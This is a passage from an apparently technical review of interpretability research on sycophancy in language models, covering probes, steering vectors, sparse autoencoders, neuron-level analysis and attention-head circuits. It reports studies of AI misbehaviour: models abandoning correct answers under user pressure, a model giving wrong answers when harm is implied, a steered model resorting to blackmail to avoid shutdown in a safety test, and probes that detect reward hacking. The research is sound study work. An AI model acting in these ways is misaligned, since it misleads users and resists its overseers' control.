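A trait vector can also come from a probe. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes to tell sycophantic dialogues from firm ones. In both kinds, the model answers a question correctly and the user says, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The model then either switches to a wrong answer or keeps the right one. Each probe estimates the probability of sycophancy from an activation vector h:

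p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights w form the vector that best separates the two groups, and the researchers used it for steering, as others use a difference in means.

They put probes on the residual stream, the blocks of neurons and individual attention heads in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Gemma, the best residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate, at layer 15, and the best neuron-block probe 97.3%, at around layer 10. Only a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave accurate probes. If probe accuracy were a good guide to what the model uses, steering should have worked well on the residual stream and the neuron blocks. The table gives the flip rates after the user's challenge.

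| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random directions in neuron blocks | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe directions in neuron blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

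A simple classifier (the probe) could read the information from the neuron blocks almost perfectly, but steering the blocks along the probe's direction affected sycophancy only about as much as steering them in a random direction. Steering the attention heads along the probe's direction had a larger effect than random steering. In Llama, it lowered the flip rate by 27 points, but random steering of the heads lowered it by 9, so only about 18 points are due to the choice of direction.

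The benefit carried over unevenly to other question sets. Head steering cut Gemma's flip rate from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU questions. On ARC, a set of science questions, the rate fell from 52.4% to 51.5%. Llama's rate fell by 5 percentage points on MMLU and by 7 on ARC. On MMLU, the instruction to stay truthful worked just as well as head steering.

Genadi and colleagues also found that the 32 attention heads with the most accurate probes attended mostly to the end of the dialogue, where the user disagrees and the model starts to apologise. The 32 heads with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly over the whole conversation. This is consistent with the first group passing on the user's doubt, but attention weights alone don't establish what a head contributes to the answer.

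Perhaps the sycophancy direction is just a truthfulness direction in reverse. Genadi and colleagues compared it with directions that earlier researchers had used to make models more truthful. Measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors, the two sets averaged −0.22 across heads. About a third of the 32 most predictive heads were the same for both. Steering for truthfulness made Gemma's first and second answers more accurate but left its flip rate unchanged, whereas steering against sycophancy lowered the flip rate with little effect on accuracy. Knowing the right answer and sticking to it under pressure therefore seem to be partly separate in the model. (Other researchers have used directions to separate different kinds of sycophancy from one another.)

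### Accidental fits and wrong labels

When activations have thousands of dimensions and there are few examples, a researcher can find a direction that separates almost any two groups. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) demonstrates this with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers challenged the models' correct answers and recorded the residual stream just before the second reply. In a pilot with 52 dialogues, a difference-in-means vector had an AUROC of 0.81 for separating the cases where Qwen gave in from those where it kept its answer. It did almost as well at every layer, which is suspicious in itself.

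The 52 dialogues came from only 13 questions, and the researchers had scored the vector on the same dialogues they built it from. When they tested each question with a vector built from the other questions, the AUROC fell to 0.53. With more data, the best held-out scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 minimum they had set in advance for a usable direction. The same procedure detected whether a prompt contained a challenge with a perfect score of 1.000, so the method was working.

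These results look very different from the 99.6% accuracy that Genadi and colleagues report. Their models were larger, and the contrasting dialogues they gave their probes include the second reply, which often begins with an apology when the model gives in. A probe could score well by detecting this sign that the model has already given in. By contrast, Aamir and Bin Adil asked whether the activations reveal what the model is about to do. Their negative result covers one position in two very small models, so larger models may still have such a direction, or it may be in the attention heads.

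Labelling errors are a separate problem. Many researchers grade answers by checking whether the text contains the correct one. If the right answer is Mars, this method marks "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct because it contains "Mars". When Aamir and Bin Adil used a language model as the judge instead, the measured rate of giving in rose by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama. Anyone building a vector from the old labels would have used many cases of giving in as examples of firmness.

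Held-out data exposes accidental fits, but it can't expose a mistake that runs through all the labels, because the held-out examples contain the same mistake. Suppose that in the two-number example the first entry tracks deference and the second tracks apologetic wording. A polite refusal to back down, at (2, 6), would score 6.0 and land on the sycophantic side. If nearly all the sycophantic responses in the data apologise and nearly all the firm ones don't, this vector will pass every held-out test. To catch the error, a researcher needs examples that separate the two, such as firm replies with apologies. (Probes for evaluation awareness have a similar weakness, since they can pick up the format of a test prompt.)

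### Different vectors with the same effect

Steering tests answer some of these doubts. If adding a vector changes a trait and random vectors of the same size don't, the vector has some causal connection with the trait. It may still not be the direction the model itself uses, because many other vectors can have the same effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is roughly

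change ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive each output score is to each entry of the activation vector. In a large model, there are usually directions v₀ that have almost no effect on the output, which means that Jv₀ is about zero. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v + v₀ steers just as well as v does.

Suppose again that activations have two entries, and that the output depends only on the first. Adding (3, 4) then has the same effect on the output as adding (3, −4), although the cosine similarity between the two vectors is −0.28. They differ when used for scoring. Along (3, −4), the average sycophantic response scores −1.8 and the average firm response −0.4, so sycophantic text gets a lower score even though adding the vector makes the model more sycophantic.

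Venkatesh and Kurapath built two vectors for each of five traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one from a difference in means and one from the direction in which activations varied most. The cosine similarities between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but steering with either gave similar trait scores. Two vectors that both have very little effect would also give similar scores, so the comparison is most informative for traits where each vector clearly changes the output on its own.

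In an experiment on the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a researcher began with a vector that made the model answer in code, then searched for others at right angles to it and to each other that had the same effect, and found around 800. These vectors had to be much longer than the original, and when the researcher shortened some of them to its length, the model stopped writing code. They may be unnatural changes to the activations that happen to produce code, rather than 800 ways in which the model represents it. One test would be to let the model write code normally and check which of the vectors its activations vary along.

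There are similar findings for the traits in this section. The earliest usable persona vectors in OLMo-3 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished model. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared a purpose-built sycophancy vector with ready-made vectors for playing various roles. Aamir and Bin Adil report that the vectors for doubting and scrutinising roles reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as the purpose-built vector did, despite pointing in a largely unrelated direction. A vector that reduces sycophancy is useful, but researchers need more evidence to call it *the* sycophancy direction.

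### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector can also work on average but fail on many individual questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied contrastive activation addition to 40 sets of questions and measured its effect on each question separately. For several traits, steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was "A", and others when it was "B", even though the researchers had balanced the two letters in the data used to build the vectors.

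Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same pattern in 36 of these question sets with Llama 2 7B. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and on 3% to 50% of them depending on the trait. Building a vector from prompts in a different style often changed its direction greatly but had little effect on how well it worked.

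A vector's effect can also weaken when the task changes. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, used the persona-vector method to build vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to short questions. Many of the vectors had much less effect when the model summarised documents or wrote emails.

Some of these failures are predictable. Each pair of examples has its own difference vector, and v is their average. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked best when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two sets of activations overlapped little along v. If the differences point in many directions, their average may describe none of the examples well. Researchers can check both conditions before steering, using the activations that went into v. In a longer study, *Understanding Unreliability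 of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour.

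## Traits in terms of learned features and neurons

Building a trait vector starts from a named trait and gives one direction, whether or not the model treats the trait as one thing. The opposite approach is to break activations into units without naming any trait, and only then to find out what each unit responds to. This could reveal distinctions that nobody thought to look for, such as one between sincere and sarcastic flattery. The drawback is that the trait a researcher cares about may have no unit of its own. (Researchers who looked for a single evaluation-awareness feature, for instance, failed to find one.)

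### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers usually use sparse autoencoders to find learned features. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more properties than its activation vectors have entries by using nearly perpendicular directions. This would explain why many neurons respond to unrelated concepts, and it would mean that researchers need a way to separate those concepts.

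Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's commercial models. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes how active each unit is:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector and cᵢ a learned number, and the maximum sets negative values to zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from the active units:

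x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction that belongs to unit i, and b is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts all of these values to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first term measures the decoder's error in reconstructing the vector. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the units. λ sets the penalty's weight.

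Suppose that x = (3, 4), that b is zero, and that the dictionary has three units with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The first two units together can reconstruct x exactly with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third can reconstruct it alone with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single unit. The penalty also makes the reconstruction inexact. If λ = 1, an activation of 4.5 on the third unit gives a loss of 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75, which is lower than the loss of 5 for an exact reconstruction.

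The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million units, but roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a given token, and the reconstruction from them explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Up to 35% of the variance was therefore missing from the reconstruction, and a trait could depend on the missing part.

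To label a unit, a researcher or a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues then checked whether the labelled concept was present in the text when the unit was active, and whether changing the unit's activation changed the model's behaviour in a matching way. For the first check, they had another model rate about 1,000 passages that activated each of four units. The strongest activations all fitted the labels well, but weaker ones fitted more loosely. For example, a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. A label written from the strongest examples may therefore poorly describe what the unit does most of the time.

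### The sycophantic praise feature

Nobody can read through millions of units, so the researchers searched for interesting ones. They wrote prompts related to a concept, kept the units that were active on all of them, and dropped those that were also active on contrasting prompts. The method therefore depends again on a concept the researcher chose, but only after training has fixed the units.

For sycophancy, *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists separate features for sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise and "me too" expressions of empathy. The sycophantic praise feature responded strongly to dialogue in which people flatter emperors and masters. The researchers tested its effect with a prompt in which a user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally replied that this is an old idiom. When the researchers held the feature at five times its highest observed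 activation, Claude called the saying brilliant and the user an unmatched genius.

This demonstration was striking in 2024 because nobody had trained the unit on examples of sycophancy, but it doesn't show that ordinary sycophancy depends on the unit. A unit that represents flattery as a subject, in novels and film scripts for example, might also produce flattery when a researcher raises its activation far beyond the normal range. Better evidence would be that the unit is active when the model flatters a user without intervention, and that suppressing the unit stops the flattery. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about lying, distinguishing between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. The unit also concerns praise, so it may have nothing to do with a model changing its answer from helium to hydrogen.

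### How stated harm changes an answer

A study in the November 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of preliminary findings, uses features to explain a behaviour that Claude 3.5 Haiku shows without any steering. The researchers gave the model 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129). They call this effect harm pressure.

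A behavioural test can't easily distinguish this from sycophantic agreement, because in both cases an added sentence changes the model's answer from correct to incorrect. It also can't distinguish a model that hides the answer from one that has lost track of it, and guessing would give an accuracy of about half.

The researchers considered three explanations. The harmful context might change which answer the model represents as true. The model might select the right answer and then replace it at a late step. Or something might prevent it from selecting the right answer at all.

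A test of the first explanation used a feature that is normally active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Under harm pressure, the feature was less active overall, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. So the model usually still represented which answer was right.

To test the other two, they looked at attention. An attention head decides how much to attend to an earlier token by multiplying two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. Both vectors are roughly sums of features, so the attention score splits into contributions from pairs of features, a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had introduced:

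score ≈ sum over all pairs of qᵢ kⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ is the activation of feature i at the current position, kⱼ is the activation of feature j at the earlier position, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly the head links the two. A positive Mᵢⱼ increases attention and a negative one reduces it.

Some of Haiku's attention heads select answers. At the position where an answer is due, a feature that marks this has a positive link with the correct-answer feature, so the heads attend to the right option and carry its letter forward. Under harm pressure, these heads often attended to the wrong option, which rules out a swap at a late step. The cause was a "refuse and redirect" feature, which in ordinary conversations is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. This feature had almost no link with the correct-answer feature but a strongly negative one with features that detect harmful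 content, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs.

This can produce a wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct option gets +6 from the normal answer-selecting link and −5 from the harm link, for a total of 1, while the wrong option gets +2 and −0.5, for a total of 1.5. The head then attends slightly more to the wrong option. Without the refuse-and-redirect feature, the totals are 6 and 2, and the head attends much more to the correct option.

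Suppressing this one feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature works through attention. This would also explain why accuracy was near one half before suppression, because the two options end up with similar scores and either can score higher.

The account of harm detection is incomplete. Suppressing a harm-detection feature on the correct option didn't reliably restore the right answers, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Harm detection may be spread over many features and layers. The learned features also don't capture every part of the activations that interacts with the refuse-and-redirect feature.

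Some evidence suggests that the mechanism extends beyond these 129 questions. The refuse-and-redirect feature also has a negative link with a feature for users listing medical symptoms, to which the model usually responds by recommending a doctor instead of giving a diagnosis. If one feature contributes to several kinds of withholding, it may be part of an explanation of a trait. Harm pressure had no effect on the base model (Haiku before assistant training), but the researchers don't know whether that training created the mechanism or only extended an existing one.

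### Which features will change behaviour

The refuse-and-redirect feature does roughly what its label suggests, but many features don't. A feature can also be very active without affecting the output much. In an example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Claude 3 Sonnet has to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was in the second group but ranked 70th by activity.

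Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two features that look almost identical by the usual measures. Both are active on the word "green" in similar texts, and both directly raise the probability of words for green. When a model answers a question about the colour of grass, both are active on the same token. Suppressing one changes the answer to red, while suppressing the other has no effect.

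The two features differ in which later features they influence. The one with no effect on the grass question connects mostly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that programmers use. The other connects to features for naming colours in words, including one for producing the word "green". To test this, the researchers asked the model for the hexadecimal value of green while suppressing the code-related feature, and it gave the code for blue.

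They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to change the answer. The score is (r − 1)/(n − 1), where r is the rank it gave the right feature and n is the size of the group. A perfect score is 0, and random ranking would average 0.5.

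| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual labels did barely better than chance. Downstream connections helped, but in a group of five, a score of 0.355 means the right feature still ranked between second and third on average. Ten groups is also a small sample.

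The same post applies the method to a behaviour closer to a trait. In one safety test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Several features had labels related to desperation, but strengthening only one of them made the model resort to blackmail. That feature connected to features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. It is similarly unclear whether the sycophantic praise feature concerns giving such praise or discussing it, and its downstream connections would be a sensible place to look.

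### Features for whole replies

Ordinary sparse autoencoders are also limited for studying traits because they process one token at a time, while a trait usually shows over a whole reply. A reply of a few hundred tokens can activate tens of thousands of features, many of which concern grammar or particular words.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme tried a simple remedy, averaging the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and training an autoencoder on the averages (*Circuits Updates*, June 2026). One test conversation asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the reply, 95, is wrong. The most active features of an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature of the turn-averaged one was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

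A model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features, because averaging loses specific words. For a trait like sycophancy, a better description of the whole turn may well matter more than those words.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

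A more basic doubt is whether the features that sparse autoencoders learn are the ones the model uses. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check them against, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a practical task, detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. They trained detectors for Gemma 2 9B on some kinds of jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training) and tested them on others. They expected detectors built from a few learned features to work better on new jailbreaks, because such detectors should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

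An ordinary probe on the residual stream had an AUROC above 0.999, even on new jailbreaks. No single feature learned by the autoencoder could separate the training examples properly. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction had an AUROC about 0.05 lower on new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

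The learned features did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the best features for telling the two sets of prompts apart was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this before training the probes, so part of the probes' success was due to the autoencoder.

Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful for exploration but unlikely to transform the field, and they shifted most of their effort to other work. Other groups had similar trouble, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) cited a growing number of negative results on practical tasks.

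It is unclear what these results imply about the model itself. Gemma may represent harmful intent as a single concept that the autoencoder failed to learn. Or harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, and a probe can find the right mixture because it is trained on labelled examples. Sycophancy could also be a mixture, given how much experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy.

### The case for ordinary neurons

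Researchers may also have given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as learned features do, with no need to train a second network.

The argument reached a wider audience in October, when Cammarata claimed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. The essay treats each neuron as having two poles, because its activation can be positive or negative. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model by its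 most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and better model designs. In this view, a neuron that seems to detect unrelated things usually began by detecting one thing and expanded to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The technical companion followed on November 10. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. They report three main results:

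- Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected blocks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.
- Using a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, when the alternative was random text.
- When they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

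These numbers are impressive for a method that needs no learned dictionary, though random text makes the detection test fairly easy. A description like "mentions of Colorado" only has to rule out passages on unrelated subjects. Loss is also an average over ordinary text, so a 2.9% rise could hide a large change in a rare behaviour. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

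The idea has also attracted commercial interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This gives Goodfire a stake in the idea's success, but the company doesn't rely only on neurons. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) used probes to detect models cheating on their tasks.

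### Replies from other researchers

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher formerly at Apollo Research, responded to the essay before the technical paper came out. Heimersheim accepts that many neurons have clearer meanings than people thought, but doubts that neurons are enough to explain a model. Language models seem to carry out more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons, which would be impossible if each neuron did only one computation. Heimersheim also objects that some of Cammarata's evidence against superposition comes from experiments that shrink a layer to ten neurons and find none that mix unrelated meanings. Superposition only works well with large numbers of neurons, so it would not be expected in such a small layer.

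inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the sparsity test to 23 open models. Keeping the rise in loss at 2.9%, the study counted how many neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The figure for the Qwen model that Goodfire tested also depends on what one counts. Tigges and colleagues left one always-active block of neurons untouched, and including it raises the share that their rule keeps from about 8% to about 18%.

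The choice of test text also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns a model must learn from the prompt, because unexpected behaviour in unusual situations is a large part of why people want interpretability.

The most useful evidence for neurons from outside Goodfire comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in Anthropic's fellows programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps to produce "John" for two inputs that look unrelated, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They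 also found that recalling one fact usually involves many neurons, most of which represent something related to it. This partly answers Heimersheim, who expects computation to be spread across neurons, because such computation can still be interpretable.

In a second post, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness Smith and colleagues also found in sparse autoencoders.

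### What the choice of unit means for a trait

If learned features are the right units, a researcher might be able to explain a broad trait with a short list of them. The harm pressure study comes close to this for one behaviour. Researchers have also used a similar approach to link persona features to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave more widely. Such an explanation would be easy to read and test, but it would miss anything the autoencoder failed to learn.

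If neurons are the right units, researchers can avoid training a second network and losing information in its reconstruction. But the explanation would probably be long. Sycophancy can show up in an answer to a chemistry question or in feedback on a poem, and a large model may use hundreds of thousands of neurons on every token. A researcher might understand each neuron involved and still not know how they combine to make the model agree with its user. They would need to group the neurons, and a good grouping might closely resemble a set of learned features.

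A trait may also have no small set of parts in either scheme. A direction built from labelled examples could still detect and change the trait, but it wouldn't explain what the trait is made of. Some researchers are proceeding without settling the dispute. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe a whole activation vector in sentences, without a fixed set of units. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-standing aim of decomposing models completely into interpretable components towards present-day safety work and descriptions at several levels of abstraction.

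## Tracing the circuit behind sycophantic agreement

Researchers can trace a circuit without settling whether learned features or neurons are the right units, because its parts can be whole attention heads. Chen and colleagues took this approach to sycophantic agreement in September 2026. They wanted to know which heads carry the user's opinion, and whether the same heads also produce the answer. Interfering with heads that do either job could stop the model from agreeing with the user, so a head's effect on the final answer doesn't show which job it does.

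### Three versions of each question

The experiment uses three versions of every four-option question. In the helium example they look like this:

| Prompt | Option B | Option D | User's stated opinion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hydrogen | Helium | None | D |
| Opinion | Hydrogen | Helium | B | B |
| Label-swapped | Helium | Hydrogen | None | B |

Each prompt ends partway through the assistant's reply, just before the letter of its answer, so the researchers can measure the model's preference from a single token.

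Comparing only the plain and opinion prompts would be misleading. The answer changes from D to B, so every component that helps to output a letter behaves differently, even if it has nothing to do with opinions. The label-swapped prompt also changes the answer from D to B, but legitimately, because B now stands for helium. A component that matters for both changes probably helps to produce answers in general, while one that matters only when the user has stated an opinion probably carries information about that opinion.

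Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 questions from 15 science, medical and engineering subjects. They kept those that the model answered correctly and still answered correctly when they swapped the labels or the texts of the options. This removes questions on which the model has memorised a letter without knowing the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a user's wrong opinion changed the answer on 32.8% of the remaining questions. A question counts if any of its three wrong options changes the answer, so a user who named one at random would change it less often. They then looked for the circuit using only the questions on which the model gave in.

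### When the opinion arrives

The logit lens is one way to follow an answer through the layers. It applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. In Llama, the probabilities of all four options stay close to 25% up to layer 16. From layer 17, the correct option's probability rises in plain runs, and the user's option's probability rises in opinion runs.

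The logit lens only detects information that is already in the form of an output token, so it will miss the opinion if the model first stores it in some other form, such as a pointer to the option the user mentioned. Chen and colleagues therefore also patched the residual stream at the last token from the plain run into the opinion run, one layer at a time. If the opinion has already reached that position, the patch overwrites it and the model should return to its original answer. If it hasn't, the patch changes little, because later layers will still bring the opinion in.

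To measure the effect, they used logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Let Δ be the logit of the plain answer minus the logit of the changed answer, which is D minus B in the helium case. The normalised logit difference is

(Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_plain − Δ_target)

Here Δ_plain comes from the plain run, Δ_target from the opinion or label-swapped run before patching, and Δ_patched from that run after patching. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's preference.

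Suppose, with invented numbers, that D leads B by 4 in the plain run and trails it by 2 in the opinion run. After a patch at some layer, D leads by 1. The normalised logit difference is

(1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5

The patch has closed half of the gap, and the model already answers D again because D is ahead. A value well below 1 can therefore still mean a changed answer.

When Chen and colleagues patched the label-swapped run, the measure stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, which matches the logit lens result. When they patched the opinion run, the measure began to rise around layer 12. The opinion therefore starts to affect the last position about five layers before the model retrieves an answer there.

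### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

They then patched one attention head at a time. From layer 17 onwards, a head's effect in the opinion run closely matched its effect in the label-swapped run (r = 0.85). These are the answer-retrieval heads, which the model uses whether or not the user has an opinion. Before layer 17, the correlation was only 0.26. Some early heads had large effects in the opinion run but little effect in the label-swapped run, and the researchers called them "opinion heads".

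Probes supported the distinction. A probe on the output of the opinion heads could read the user's answer in opinion runs, but it could not read the correct answer well in either kind of run. The output of the answer-retrieval heads encoded the answer the model was about to give, which was the correct answer in plain runs and the user's answer in opinion runs.

An opinion head might pass on the answer itself ("hydrogen") or only a reference to it ("the option the user named"). To find out which, Chen and colleagues copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one, where a reference should lose most of its meaning but an answer should not. Copying from answer-retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely in the second. Copying from opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect, so these heads seem to carry mostly a reference.

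### Switching the opinion heads off

The sycophancy rate on the questions used for this analysis is 100% by construction. Replacing the outputs of Llama's four most influential opinion heads with their outputs from the plain run reduced the rate to 13.5%.

Patching needs a matching prompt without the opinion, which isn't available in ordinary use, so Chen and colleagues also ablated the heads by setting their outputs to zero. Ablation is cruder because it removes everything a head does, including anything unrelated to opinions. Even so, ablating a small set of heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely affected accuracy on plain prompts.

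The other two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it, rely on more heads.

| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where answer retrieval begins | 17 | 18 | 28 |
| Sycophancy after patching the top opinion heads | 13.5% (4 heads) | 18.6% (10 heads) | 23.0% (10 heads) |
| Largest gain in accuracy on opinion prompts from ablating one head | 44 points | 16.0 points | 17.8 points |
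| Largest loss of accuracy on plain prompts from ablating one head | 6 points | 4.9 points | 5.3 points |

Patching ten more heads in Gemma reduced the rate to 13.1%. A very short list of responsible heads is thus a feature of Llama more than of sycophantic agreement, and anyone who wants to intervene in another model will have to identify that model's heads separately.

### Opinions in other forms

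Perhaps the opinion heads only respond to a letter in brackets. Chen and colleagues tested this by finding the early heads with the largest effects in other formats and comparing them with those from the original prompts. The results for Llama were:

| Format | Correlation of head effects with the original format | Heads shared among the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form trivia, with no option letters | 0.85 | 8 |
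| Opinion given in a second turn, after a correct answer | 0.73 | 8 |
| Opinion that describes the answer without naming it | 0.86 | 8 |
| "Are you sure?", with no answer proposed | 0.27 | 4 |

In the hardest test, the user describes the answer instead of naming it, for example "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. The description shares no words with the option, so a head that copies matching text would not help, yet the same heads still carried the opinion. They also did not meet the standard criteria for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

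The second-turn test isolates the effect of the user's opinion less well. It compares the end of the first turn with the end of the second, and by then the prompt also contains the model's first answer, which could account for some of the measured effect.

"Are you sure?" is the exception. Some heads that promoted switching answers after this question had opposed it when the user proposed an answer. Probes showed that several of these heads encode the model's original, correct answer during the second turn, which would make sense if they suppress it. This evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence for the opinion heads, because a head can encode an answer without suppressing it. A direct test would measure whether these heads lower the correct answer's logit.

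Mistral also used largely different heads for this kind of pushback. Gemma gave in on only 0.8% of questions, and those 12 examples were too few to analyse. Genadi and colleagues built their probes from "are you sure?" dialogues, so the heads they steered may correspond to the suppressing heads rather than the opinion heads. They used different models, though, so the heads cannot be matched directly.

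### Redirected or erased

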